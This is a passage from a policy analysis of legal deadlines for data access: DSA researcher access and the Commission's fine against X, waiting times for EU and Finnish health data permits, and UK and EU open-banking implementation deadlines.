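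Posts also disappear while researchers wait. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts in the test became inaccessible, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political content, and some of the lost posts had already reached millions of viewers. The European Commission saw the same problem at X, where disinformation and hate speech often vanish within weeks, so researchers who regained access could not recover all they had missed. A researcher who waits 69 days for approval therefore receives a smaller and less harmful set of posts than she would have with immediate access.

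Bekavac and Palmieri point out that a platform could approve every eligible researcher within days, charge nothing and still supply an incomplete dataset. A deadline for public data therefore needs a test of completeness as well as speed. Their method tests completeness by comparing what the research tool returns with what the platform shows its users.

### The penalties in the Act

The European Commission has the exclusive power to enforce Article 40 against the largest platforms and search engines. Under Article 74 of the DSA, it can fine a company up to 6% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

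Article 76 adds periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of continued non-compliance. The limit is easy to misquote as 5% of annual turnover because the article's wording combines daily income and annual turnover in one awkward phrase. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion averages €10 million a day, so its penalty could be at most €500,000 a day.

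Neither penalty starts automatically when a platform ignores a researcher. The Commission must first investigate, give the company a chance to respond and adopt a decision. It can then enforce that decision with periodic penalties, starting from a date it chooses. It can also use them to make a company hand over information during an investigation or keep commitments the Commission has made binding. In extreme cases the EU can suspend a service (Brussels Signal, *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine*, 2026). None of these measures sets a date from which a platform must pay for delaying an individual researcher's access.

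### The case against X

X was the first company fined under the DSA. The Commission's decision is a good source on how a platform handles applications, because investigators obtained internal documents and interviewed researchers. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released a partly redacted copy in January 2026, and the Commission published the decision in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

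Article 40(12) began to apply to X on 28 August 2023. X had ended its free programme for academics that spring, and for ten weeks after the obligation took effect it offered no dedicated replacement. Researchers could pay for commercial access, which cost $5,000 a month at the second-highest level. A cheaper subscription provided 10,000 posts a month, while X's users publish several hundred million a day. X later told the Commission that researchers could also have requested free access through a general enquiries email address, but none of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known this.

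On 12 October 2023 the European Commission asked X how it was complying. X introduced an application form on 9 November and received 143 applications by the end of the year. It approved none of them before 26 January 2024, almost five months after the duty began. The Commission found that X's internal instructions had no clear process for approving anyone until January, which was one likely reason for the delay. Three employees reviewed the applications alongside other work.

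X repeatedly left applicants without an answer for more than a month, and sometimes replied only when they asked for an update. But it expected them to answer its questions within two weeks, according to Marsh and Seiling. One researcher outside the EU answered several rounds of questions over four months before X rejected him because of his location, which it had known from the start. Most rejection emails used a standard text that named a legal condition but did not explain how the applicant had failed to meet it. In these emails, X also said that it did not monitor replies.

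When the company under study does the vetting, researchers may also drop questions before they apply, and statistics on response times and rejections will not show this. One successful applicant told the Commission about writing a deliberately cautious proposal that X would find impossible to reject. The proposal concerned misinformation about an election, and X asked three times for confirmation that the project would not look at misinformation more broadly.

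The Commission's own procedure was slow as well.

| Step | Date | Months since the duty began |
|---|---|---|
| Article 40(12) applies to X | 28 August 2023 | 0 |
| Commission opens formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 | 4 |
| Commission sends X its preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 10 |
| Commission adopts its decision and fines X | 5 December 2025 | 27 |
| Commission accepts X's plan to comply | July 2026 | 35 |
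| X's time to carry out the plan ends | January 2027 | 41 |

The investigation began quickly, and the Commission reached preliminary findings in less than seven months. The longest wait was the almost 17 months between those findings and the final decision, in which the Commission had to answer X's objections on three subjects. Researchers who applied in November 2023 may thus wait more than three years for the system that the law had required from the beginning. X gave some applicants access in the meantime, but with limits that the Commission considered too strict.

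The total fine was €120 million, including €40 million for the failures on researcher access. The rest was for X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. The Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk’s X €120m for transparency violations* (2025) reported that the total was lower than expected. The €40 million comes to about €48,000 a day over the 830 days between the start of the duty and the decision.

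The decision also clarified that other platforms may not reject researchers for lacking an affiliation or living outside the EU, or make payment the only way to get access. They also have to accept a wide range of projects. X had argued that researchers must use the data "solely" to study systemic risks in the EU, and that this limited the topic of the whole project. The Commission accepts that a study of election manipulation around the world can contribute to understanding the risks to European elections.

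The Commission's position on scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages, may matter more for speed. X's terms of service banned scraping without written consent. The Commission concluded that a platform cannot use such terms to stop eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. According to Marsh and Seiling, researchers do not need to ask first, because waiting for permission could itself cause undue delay. A platform may still detect and block them, and they would then have to show that they meet the conditions. But a researcher with the necessary technical skills and some tolerance for legal risk can start at once.

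### How X and other platforms defend themselves

X blames the Commission for much of the confusion, arguing that the conditions in Article 40(12) were unclear and that the Commission was late in adopting the delegated regulation that would have explained them. But X confuses two routes to data. The DSA calls for that regulation to govern access by regulators and vetted researchers, while the duty to share public data applied without it. X has a better point about the general lack of guidance. Under the law, a platform cannot tell whether 20 days is prompt or 40 days is too slow, and a fixed deadline would protect a conscientious company as well as the applicant.

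X also cited privacy in its defence, telling the European Commission that businesses or hostile governments could pose as researchers to gather information about users or manipulate elections. It added that public data can become sensitive when someone analyses them in bulk or keeps posts that users have deleted. These risks are real and justify some vetting, but X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it is difficult to see why independent researchers needed much closer scrutiny than customers. Bekavac and Palmieri think these sales are enough to refute the confidentiality argument, and note that other companies also sell social media data for commercial monitoring.

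X also challenged the evidence, pointing out that the Weizenbaum Institute's early report relied on volunteers and did not disclose its sample size, and that the Commission had examined in depth only four rejections, chosen because they looked particularly flawed. These sources are weak as statistics, but the Commission's finding that X approved nobody for almost five months comes from X's own records.

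X's objection to comparisons with the old Twitter programme deserves more weight. X argued that companies will have a reason not to exceed their legal duties if regulators treat past generosity as the standard. A legislator could avoid this problem by stating a minimum volume of data in the law. X considered its own limit of a million posts a month sufficient, citing one applicant who had asked for only 250,000 and other platforms with stricter limits. The Commission disagreed about the volume, but it did not find a breach in how long X granted access, for which the standard initial period was six months.

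X said that the DSA does not require detailed reasons for rejecting an application, and Article 40(12) contains no such requirement. The Commission still considered X's explanations inadequate, because applicants could not correct or challenge a refusal they did not understand. An express duty to give reasons would have avoided this dispute.

### What X did after the fine

X had 90 working days to submit a plan for ending its breach on researcher access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. That period ended in mid-April 2026. The Commission accepted the plan on 15 July, according to Reuters' *EU accepts action plan by Elon Musk's X to become more transparent*.

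The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists X's main promises, which are to provide free access, screen applications better and faster, and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has six months to make the changes, after which it will undergo an external audit. If the auditor recommends improvements, X must carry them out in full.

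On 15 June the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national Coordinators, judged X's plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of the arrangements for the audit. The Commission accepted the plan a month later after clarifying several points X must take into account. In its announcement it described faster screening but gave no number of days, so researchers still cannot tell when X is late.

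Bekavac and Palmieri identify other gaps. X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much that is. It will no longer forbid scraping in its terms, but it has not promised not to block researchers by technical means. They also worry that the auditor will check only whether X has a form and a procedure, not whether the data are complete. X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of the DSA's annual audits, which somewhat supports their concern.

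While preparing its plan, X also challenged the decision. Heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* reports that Elon Musk, X.AI Holdings and two X companies brought three separate cases on 16 February 2026. The cases are before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that the text does not contain. It also disputes the calculation of the fine and says the Commission ignored how new the alleged infringement was. In a public statement quoted by Bitdefender, X accused the Commission of a superficial investigation and "prosecutorial bias". Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States has announced it will support Musk's side in court.

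Under the EU treaties, challenging the decision in court does not suspend it, so X has to improve access while the court considers whether the Commission interpreted the duty correctly. If X wins on this point, other platforms could go back to narrower eligibility rules. If it loses, the court will have confirmed researchers' rights that currently rest on the Commission's interpretation.

### AliExpress, Meta and TikTok

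Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger note that the Commission first requested information from 17 large platforms on how they were complying with Article 40(12). It then opened formal proceedings against several companies, and the results so far have varied.

AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, settled its case with the Commission. The Commission opened the case in March 2024 and made the company's commitments binding in June 2025, about 22 months after the duty began and five months sooner than the decision against X. AliExpress paid no fine for its conduct on data access. Scott and Seiling regard the outcome as a useful baseline because it gives researchers more than one way to obtain data. If AliExpress breaks its commitments, the Commission can impose fines and periodic penalties without first proving the original breach.

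The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and its case against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025, almost 26 months after the duty began, it announced its preliminary view that both companies had made access too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. TikTok responded that looser safeguards could put the DSA in conflict with the GDPR and asked regulators to explain how it should satisfy both. Meta denied any breach and said its improved tools met the legal requirements.

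At a meeting with platforms in May 2026, almost 33 months after the duty began to apply, the Commission summarised its action on transparency for researchers. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* mentions proceedings, AliExpress's commitments and the decision against X, but no final decision against Meta or TikTok.

Formal proceedings can change a company's behaviour before they end. X launched its application form four weeks after the Commission's first questions, and TikTok's acceptance rate rose by 42 percentage points in the year after its case began. YouTube's rate also rose, by 28 points, so the Commission's case may explain only part of TikTok's improvement. Democracy Reporting International (2025) compared seven services in December 2025 and found progress in some places and significant barriers in others. The seven included Bluesky, a smaller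 social network that Scott and Seiling praise for giving outsiders wholesale access to its data.

### Suing for access in Berlin

A researcher who cannot wait for the Commission can try suing the platform. On 12 February 2026, Marsh and Seiling wrote in their analysis of the X decision that it was still unclear how a researcher should challenge a platform's refusal. Five days later, the Berlin appeals court ruled for DRI in the Hungarian election case. The ruling established that, at least in this case, a researcher could sue X in Germany even though its EU base is in Ireland.

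Going to court can be much faster than waiting for the Commission, as DRI's two cases show. In the German election case, DRI obtained an order 17 days before the vote, within weeks of renewing its application. The Commission took 27 months to reach a decision on the same duty. Courts can act quickly because they can grant urgent temporary relief after a limited examination of the facts, whereas the Commission has to build a complete case that will survive an appeal.

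Although the court ruled quickly, X supplied no data before the German election, and the court later lifted its order for lack of urgency. If Article 40(12) set a deadline in days, researchers would know when to go to court, and judges would have a clear date from which to assess urgency.

Lawsuits also help fewer researchers than a decision by the Commission. DRI had the support of the litigation group GFF, but most university teams have no such backing. The order concerned one project on one platform. Another researcher can cite the reasoning but still has to apply, wait for a refusal and bring a separate case, perhaps before a court in another country that takes a different view.

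The order concerning Hungary took effect 54 days before the country's election on 12 April 2026, which left time to collect and analyse campaign posts if X complied promptly. The side that won the case published its account on 6 March, too early to establish whether the data arrived before the election.

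## Health data permits and delivery deadlines

Under the DSA, a national authority sets the delivery deadline each time it orders a platform to share non-public data, whereas the EU's law on health records sets the deadline in advance.

Regulation (EU) 2025/327 creates the European Health Data Space. Part of it covers the use of health records in patients' own care, and Chapter IV covers "secondary use", the reuse of records for research, statistics, policymaking and similar purposes.

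Nobody can apply under Chapter IV yet. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but this chapter applies only from 26 March 2029, or from 26 March 2031 for some data, including genetic and clinical trial data. By 26 March 2027, each EU country must designate at least one health data access body to decide on applications, and the European Commission must produce standard forms. Until 2029, the best test of such deadlines is Finland, which created a similar authority under a 2019 national law.

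### From the catalogue to an application

Data holders include hospitals, insurers, registries and research institutes. Each must describe its datasets to the authority and check the descriptions at least once a year. The authority publishes the descriptions in a national catalogue, and the Commission will link the national catalogues. Publicly funded datasets must also carry a quality label, which covers, where applicable, the time needed to supply the data after a permit is granted. Researchers could therefore compare datasets by delivery time before applying.

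Any person or organisation may apply, including a drug company. Unlike the DSA, the regulation does not require applicants to be independent of commercial interests, but it does restrict what they may use the data for. Scientific research must relate to health or care and aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. The regulation bans uses such as advertising or raising someone's insurance premiums.

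Researchers receive anonymous data by default. Those who need to follow individual patients through their records can ask for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, but must justify the request. The application must also describe the security measures, the computing tools and how long the project needs the data.

A researcher who wants records from several countries files one application, and the system forwards it to each authority. Each authority decides separately, so she could receive Finnish data while waiting for a French permit.

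### The decision deadline

Under Article 68(4), the authority has three months from receiving a complete application to issue or refuse a permit, slightly less than the 80 working days under the DSA. It has no deadline for checking whether the application is complete. Juuti, Amorim and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline for health data access bodies on the procedures and formats*, suggest a target of five to ten working days for this check. The guideline is not binding, but Findata, the Finnish permit authority, led the work and started from its own procedures. If the application is incomplete, the applicant has four weeks to supply what is missing, or the authority will not issue a permit.

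The authority can extend the three months by another three, but it must tell the applicant why. It may take into account the number of applications it has received, so an understaffed authority can lawfully extend the deadline because of a backlog.

Juuti and colleagues also think that the three-month period pauses whenever the authority asks the applicant for more information, and that the authority may ask as often as necessary. Article 68 does not mention such a pause, so an applicant could dispute this reading. If authorities adopt it, three rounds of questions with two weeks for each answer would add six weeks to the wait without counting toward the three months.

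Some applications follow a different timetable:

- Public bodies with a legal mandate in public health get a decision within two months, which the authority can extend by one month, when they need data for certain official purposes.
- If all the data come from a "trusted" data holder, one that has its own secure environment and the expertise to assess applications, that holder has two months to propose a decision and the authority has two more to make it.
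- If a researcher wants only anonymous statistics, the authority has three months to assess the request and should "where possible" answer it within a further three.

The trusted-holder procedure allows four months for a decision, one month more than the ordinary procedure without an extension, even though it is supposed to be simpler. It may still save time later, because the trusted holder prepares the data and provides access itself. The deadline for supplying anonymous statistics is the weakest, although they carry the least privacy risk.

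Some respondents to a public consultation on the guideline asked for a faster procedure for low-risk applications. Juuti and colleagues rejected the idea because the regulation neither provides for one nor allows countries to create one. However, authorities don't have to process applications in order of arrival and may prioritize urgent ones.

Applicants will be able to learn from each other's mistakes more easily than under the DSA. The authority must publish each application soon after it arrives. It must also publish each permit or refusal, with the reasons, within 30 working days of the decision.

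### From the permit to usable data

The authority must request the data from the holder "immediately" after issuing the permit. Juuti and colleagues insert another step, which gives the applicant 28 days to accept the permit and its estimated fees. If the applicant does not respond, the authority treats the application as withdrawn.

Article 60(2) requires the data holder to supply the data to the authority within a reasonable time, and no later than three months after receiving the request. The authority can extend this by up to three months in justified cases. The authority then checks the data, combines records from different holders and removes or replaces identifying details. Article 68(7) gives the authority two months from receiving the data to make them available to the researcher, unless the authority specifies a longer period. The article doesn't limit that longer period, so the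 authority has no firm final deadline.

Researchers work in a secure processing environment that only people named in the permit can enter. They may take out results such as tables and charts once the authority has checked that these contain no personal data.

Payment can add to the wait. *Guideline for health data access bodies on fees and penalties for non-compliance* (Baussand, Valieri and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the authority send one invoice at the start, collect the money in instalments, and stop work on an application until each payment arrives. A slow university finance office could therefore delay a project even if the authority and the hospital are on time. The guideline also notes that one or two years can pass between a grant proposal and the award, by which time a cost estimate may be out of date. Countries may set lower fees for university researchers.

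Most arguments about trade secrets should take place before the authority issues the permit. Juuti and colleagues advise the authority to ask data holders, while assessing an application, whether they can extract the requested data and whether any of them are commercially sensitive. The authority can then attach conditions, and it must refuse access if it cannot adequately control a serious risk to trade secrets. Under the DSA, a platform raises such objections after it receives the order. Consulting data holders earlier takes up part of the decision period, but it should leave fewer disputes to settle while their own deadline is running.

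A permit can last up to ten years, and the authority can extend it once by up to ten more. If data arrive late, the researcher can therefore ask for more time, whereas a vetted researcher under the DSA may have to submit a new application.

### A normal calendar and a long one

The table shows the latest dates for an application that is complete on 1 June 2029. These dates apply if the researcher accepts the permit at once, the authority contacts the data holder the same day, and nobody pauses a deadline.

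| Step | Normal limit | Latest date | Limit with extension | Latest date with extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority issues the permit (Article 68(4)) | 3 months | 1 September 2029 | 6 months | 1 December 2029 |
| Data holder supplies the data (Article 60(2)) | 3 months | 1 December 2029 | 6 months | 1 June 2030 |
| Authority makes the data available (Article 68(7)) | 2 months | 1 February 2030 | No fixed maximum | 1 August 2030, if it takes the normal 2 months |

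The normal total is eight months, or 14 months with both three-month extensions. If the authority also takes ten working days to check the application, and the researcher takes the full four weeks to complete it and 28 days to accept the permit, more than 16 months pass between the first submission and the data. The total can be longer still, because the authority can extend the last step and may be able to pause the first.

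These periods suit long-term research better than emergencies. A university team that applied in June to study the coming winter's flu season might not receive any records until February, even if everyone met the normal deadlines.

### Penalties for late data holders

Under Article 63(4), an authority can charge a data holder a periodic penalty for each day of delay if the holder is clearly trying to obstruct the use of the data or misses the deadline in Article 60(2). The authority doesn't have to prove bad intent when a delivery is late, which makes the penalty easier to apply.

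Before imposing the penalty, the authority must notify the holder and allow it time to respond, up to a maximum of four weeks. It must then explain its decision and set a reasonable period for compliance. The text leaves unclear whether the penalty also covers the days of delay before that decision. If it does not, a holder could be several weeks late without being penalized.

The regulation leaves the daily amount and any ceiling to the authority and national law. Baussand and colleagues advise authorities to record how they calculate each penalty so they can defend it later. The Commission must issue guidelines on penalties by 26 March 2032, three years after researchers can first apply. Until then, a hospital group in one country could pay far more for the same delay than a group in another.

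The authority can fine a data holder up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for breaching its duties, either in addition to the daily penalty or instead of it. If the holder then disobeys an enforcement measure, the maximum doubles to €20 million or 4%.

If a holder repeatedly fails to cooperate, the authority can also bar it for up to five years from applying for other holders' data. The holder must still supply its own data during that time. The ban could seriously harm a university hospital or drug company that depends on outside records for its research, but it has little effect on an organisation that never applies for data.

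Financial penalties may work less well on public hospitals and national registries, which own many of the most useful datasets. Article 64(6) lets each country decide whether authorities can fine public bodies. It does not remove their power to charge daily penalties, but a public hospital may have to pay these from its budget for care, which could make an authority reluctant to demand them.

### When the authority is late

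The European Commission's original proposal of May 2022 gave the authority two months to decide, with a possible extension of two more, and required it to issue the permit if it missed the deadline. The final law extended both periods to three months and dropped that requirement, so a researcher who hears nothing after six months still has no right to the data.

The regulation also does not penalise a late authority. Article 81 lets researchers complain to a health data access body, but this may be the same body that caused the delay. They can also use any remedies available under national law. According to Juuti and colleagues, applicants can appeal against an authority's final decisions under national administrative law. If the authority has not made a decision, there is nothing to appeal against, so the applicant would need a national procedure for challenging inaction.

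The regulation relies more on resources and public reporting. Countries must give their authorities enough money, staff and expertise. Every two years, each authority must report the average number of days between an application and access to the data. This is a better measure than the time to a decision because it includes the time the data holder takes and the time needed to prepare the data, but an average can hide a few very long waits. The first reports are unlikely to appear before 2031.

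### Finland's waiting times

Finland's Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data took effect on 1 May 2019 and created Findata. Until a reform in 2026, a researcher who wanted records from more than one organisation generally had to apply through Findata, which had to decide within three months of receiving a complete application, with a possible extension.

TEHDAS's *Finland country visit factsheet* (2023), from an EU project that helped prepare the health data space, mentions reports of early waits of up to 14 months at Findata. By the time of the visit, Findata was checking applications within a week and deciding in three to four months on average. Access through a single data holder took two to three months.

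Findata took a median of 82 days to reach a decision in 2024, and its fastest decision took ten days. These figures come from *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), a summary of Findata's annual review by Quantify Research, which itself obtains Findata permits. Findata received 316 applications that year and made 340 decisions, so it was probably reducing its backlog.

The median of 82 days was about nine days under the three-month limit. This is a clear improvement on 14 months, but half of the cases took longer than the median, and some of those may well have taken more than three months. The 2024 decisions included 183 amendments to existing permits and 114 new permits. An amendment might only add a colleague or extend an end date, so if the median covers all the decisions, applicants for new permits probably waited longer than 82 days.

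The 82 days also end when the permit is issued, before the researcher has any data. The fees give some idea of how much work remains. TEHDAS found that about 87% of the access fees went to data holders, which charged for extracting and delivering the data, and about 13% went to Findata. Faster permit decisions can therefore speed up only part of the process.

Statistics Finland, the national statistics office and a data holder, had its own queue for licences, separate from Findata's. *Solutions are sought to reduce backlog in research services* (2020) reports that the office's queue was nearly 12 months for requests that combined data in complicated ways. A senior official called the situation deplorable for researchers and said that demand had grown faster than the office could respond.

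On 11 May 2026, the office was processing 31 applications. Statistics Finland's *Application processing queue* (2026) lists a wait of about four weeks before processing begins for minor changes and some standard licences. These applications are simpler than the requests that took a year in 2020, so the figures do not show how much the office has improved. Researchers can see the current queue before they apply, without waiting for an annual average.

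### What caused the delays

Researchers, hospitals and lawmakers mostly blamed Findata's central role. Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, a law firm's summary, describes complaints that the system was too slow and created bottlenecks. Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö StVM 15/2025 vp* (2025), a report by the Finnish parliament's health committee, reached a similar conclusion after the committee heard from universities, hospitals, public agencies and Findata. People had found the centralised model inflexible and problematic, and the committee had been asking the government for changes since 2021.

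The procedures that Findata recommends to other countries suggest that poor applications are another cause. Juuti and colleagues want authorities to screen applications for missing information before assessing them, and to list all the gaps at once if possible. They also recommend a helpdesk that puts researchers in touch with data holders before they apply, because no authority can know every dataset or field of research. They expect this to reduce errors and save everyone time.

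An authority's average processing time leaves out some of the worst delays, because it doesn't count projects for which researchers cannot lawfully apply or do not know which law to apply under. From the beginning, it was unclear how the act fitted with Finland's laws on clinical research. According to the government's explanation of the reform, which the committee cites, data collection for many large long-term follow-up studies had long been at a standstill.

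Finland later removed clinical research from the permit system on 1 January 2026, according to *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use* from Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency. The ethics committee or agency that reviews a clinical trial now also decides whether the trial needs the records, and participants must consent. A government bill from the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, *HE 110/2026 vp* (2026), would also exempt consent-based studies of rare diseases, with the first changes planned for 2027.

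For other research, parliament's committee backed a mixed system planned to start on 1 May 2026. A researcher who needs records from several organisations can still send one application to Findata or apply to each organisation separately. If the organisations all approve, they choose one of several public bodies to combine the records. If they can't agree, Findata combines them.

Companies generally preferred the central service, while the regional authorities that run Finnish healthcare wanted to handle more applications themselves. A researcher who needs data from two well-organised hospitals might get it faster by applying to each separately. If she needed data from ten organisations, she would have to wait for the slowest, and any of them could refuse. Experts also told the committee that what combined datasets might reveal can be hard to judge. A hospital may know that its own records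 are safe to share, but not how easily someone could identify a patient by linking those records to another hospital's.

More organisations will also need trained staff. The government first planned no extra money for this work, but then proposed €1 million for the regional authorities in the 2026 budget. Divided equally among the 21 regions, this would be less than €50,000 each. That would hardly pay for one full-time specialist, so the reform could replace one large queue with many smaller ones.

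### Fast permits and patients' privacy

Patients who want better treatments may still object to judging an authority by its speed, because an authority close to its deadline might approve more sensitive details than a project needs, or look less closely at an applicant's security plan. Witnesses told the Finnish committee that the reform allows wide use of information from the most private parts of people's lives. They wanted authorities to record how they had decided that the data were necessary, so that the decision could be checked later. The committee's list of witnesses includes doctors' associations and the drug industry but no patients' organisation, and the Finnish consumers' union had no comments.

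Faster permits also leave patients less time to opt out. Article 71 of the EU regulation (EUR-Lex) lets people withdraw their records from secondary use at any time without giving a reason, but withdrawal does not affect permits already issued. A patient who learns of a project when the authority publishes the application can keep her data out only if she opts out before the permit is issued. If the authority issues it after ten days, she has little time to notice the application, and researchers could then use her records for years. A short minimum period between publication and approval would help, although it would delay every project.

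In Finland, people who have received care from several providers may have to contact each one separately to opt out. The committee called on the government to consider a central service for these requests.

The main reply to these concerns is that researchers never take the records away. If a researcher breaks the rules, the authority can revoke the permit and stop the work, though it cannot do so merely because it approved the permit hastily. Copies on researchers' own computers would be much harder to recover. The authority can also fine anyone who removes personal data from the environment or tries to identify patients up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, and exclude them for up to five years.

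Having researchers work on a secure computer system instead of sending them files protects well against leaks, which makes a fast permit decision safer. It does not help a patient who objects to a project's purpose, such as a company using her records to develop a product. Careful assessment before the permit is granted and the chance to opt out matter more to her than the system's security.

Strict security requirements can also slow research. Finnish law allowed secure environments abroad to qualify, but none did, and the committee thought foreign institutions were unlikely to pay for an audit against Finnish rules. Foreign researchers could log in to Finnish environments remotely, but this had not been enough for international projects. The reform therefore allows special permits for other secure environments, such as one at a well-known foreign university, if the data are anonymous or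 pseudonymised and the protection is adequate. Some witnesses objected that these environments would not have to meet the same precise standards as Finnish ones. The arrangement is meant to last only until common EU requirements apply in March 2029.

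## Financial data through a permanent connection

Under the DSA and the EU's health regulation, applicants must wait for a decision each time they apply. Laws on financial data avoid this by requiring banks to build a permanent technical connection through which authorised users can obtain data at any time. The law sets a date by which the connection must work and may also set a reliability standard. The customer's consent replaces an authority's decision on each request, and the data arrive in seconds.

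These laws serve customers and the firms they choose, not researchers. They are meant to increase competition, for example by letting a budgeting app show accounts from several banks together or a lender check an applicant's income without paper statements. The industry calls this open banking.

### How a request works

Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to read her current account. She selects her bank in the app, which sends her to the bank's own website or app. She proves her identity there, so the budgeting app never learns her password, and confirms what data it may see. The bank issues the budgeting app an access token, a digital key that works only for her account and the agreed data. The app sends the token with each request, and the bank's computers check it and return her balance or transactions without an employee reviewing the request.

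In the UK and the EU, most of the vetting happens before a firm can read customers' accounts. A financial supervisor must first authorise or register the firm, which then identifies itself to each bank with a digital certificate.

The older method is screen scraping. The customer gives the app her bank password, and the app logs in as her and copies what appears on the screen. This needs no cooperation from the bank, but the app can access everything she can, and the bank may struggle to tell the app from a thief.

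### What researchers can do with customers' consent

A researcher can recruit volunteers and either collect their data through an authorised firm or ask them to download their own statements. For example, if a team studying overdraft charges recruited 2,000 people and used a firm, the transactions could arrive the same day that everyone had consented. Finding the volunteers, getting ethical approval and signing a contract with the firm would take longer.

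This method has two serious limits. People who agree to share their bank records may differ from those who refuse. The records also show only what happened in each volunteer's account, not how the bank decided whom to offer a loan or whom to investigate for fraud. Volunteers' data can reveal that two similar people paid different charges, but explaining the difference may require the bank's internal data, which these laws do not cover.

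The main US rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), would also limit a firm's use of a customer's data to what is reasonably necessary for the product or service she requested. A budgeting app therefore could not simply pass its users' records to a university. Researchers would probably have to set up the study as a service that each participant asked for.

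### The UK's 2018 deadline

On 2 February 2017, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered the country's nine largest current-account banks to develop common technical standards and release data on personal and business current accounts by 13 January 2018. The order left the details of the standards to the banks, according to *CMA order puts onus on industry*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The banks had less than a year to comply, although they had known the outline of the plan since August 2016.

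Six of them told the CMA before the deadline that they could not release everything in time. On 19 December 2017 the CMA issued directions, which are binding instructions, to each of the six. The directions set a timetable for the missing data and required progress reports. The CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*, the case's official web page, records when each set of directions was lifted.

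| Bank | Directions lifted | Days after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| RBS (now NatWest) | 27 February 2018 | 45 |
| Nationwide | 6 March 2018 | 52 |
| HSBC | 13 June 2018 | 151 |
| Barclays | 20 July 2018 | 188 |
| Bank of Ireland | 12 December 2018 | 333 |
| Santander | 29 September 2021 | 1,355 |

These figures somewhat overstate the delays, because the CMA lifted directions only after someone had confirmed that the bank complied. The delays at RBS and Nationwide probably affected few customers. *Six of the nine biggest banks* (Riddy, 2018) reports that the system began with a controlled test and was due to open to consumers in March. Lloyds, Danske Bank and Allied Irish Banks received no directions over these data.

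Santander's figure is for one subsidiary, Cater Allen. The CMA changed the directions twice before Cater Allen complied, then granted it an exception to the order in March 2025. Lawmakers could save both companies and regulators this kind of effort by deciding early which small subsidiaries a law should cover.

Later parts of the project had their own deadlines, including one for "app-to-app redirection", which lets a customer approve a request in her bank's mobile app instead of logging in through a browser. The order had created the post of Implementation Trustee, the head of the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), to keep the banks to an agreed timetable. In December 2018 the trustee issued directions to Bank of Ireland, Danske and HSBC, which expected delays of up to six months, according to OBIE's *Trustee Directions issued to Bank of Ireland, Danske Bank and HSBCG* (2018).

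By April 2019, four of the nine banks had met the app-to-app deadline, according to OBIE's *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019). The CMA gave directions to the other five and made those expecting the longest delays hire outside professionals to check their plans and monitor their progress. Lloyds, Danske and Santander satisfied the CMA within eight months, and HSBC did so in August 2020. The CMA did not lift Bank of Ireland's directions until June 2023, more than four years after issuing them.

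The project's completion date is unclear. In January 2023 the trustee advised that the six largest banks had completed everything on the timetable, and the CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision* accepted this. That was five years after the original deadline, but the CMA had changed the timetable several times, partly because of COVID-19, and added a new type of payment. In June 2023 the CMA wrote to Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland because they had not delivered that payment feature, which had been due by July 2022. In September 2024 the CMA was still exchanging letters with the implementation body about remaining items.

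The CMA could not fine a bank for breaching the order until January 2025, when it gained that power under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Even without fines, eight of the nine banks had supplied the original account data within a year of the deadline. The CMA knew about the delays in advance, set each bank a new timetable and published the results. Fines might have made the slowest banks move faster, but some of the delay may have come from old computer systems that the banks could not have fixed quickly even if fined.

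### The EU's performance standards

The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gave customers in the EU a right to share their payment account data with an authorised firm, or to let such a firm start a payment for them. EU countries had to apply the directive from 13 January 2018, but the detailed standards for the connection, in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, applied only from 14 September 2019. For the 20 months in between, customers had a right to share their data but no guarantee of a dedicated interface that met those standards.

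The standards require a bank's dedicated interface to be at least as available and as fast as the online service the bank offers its own customers. They do not set a fixed percentage of requests that must succeed. Every quarter, the bank must publish statistics on both the interface and the online service so that outsiders can compare them.

This benchmark makes it harder for a bank to neglect the connection that its competitors depend on. If the bank improves its own app, it must also bring the interface up to the same level. But a bank with an unreliable website may offer an equally unreliable interface. A minimum percentage would prevent this, but a bank could then meet the minimum while giving its own customers much better service.

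The EU standards also include a fallback channel. If a bank's interface fails to answer five requests in a row within 30 seconds, a firm may presume that the interface is down. A firm that identifies itself can then use the bank's ordinary online service, without a regulator's permission, until the interface works again. This lets the customer get her data while the bank fixes the problem.

Banks can apply for an exemption from providing this fallback. Their national supervisor must first be satisfied that the interface meets the performance standards and that firms have used it widely for at least three months. If the bank then falls short for more than two consecutive weeks, the supervisor must withdraw the exemption, and the bank has at most two months to set up a fallback. This gives banks a reason to keep their interfaces reliable even if they don't expect a fine.

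### Obstacles that availability figures miss

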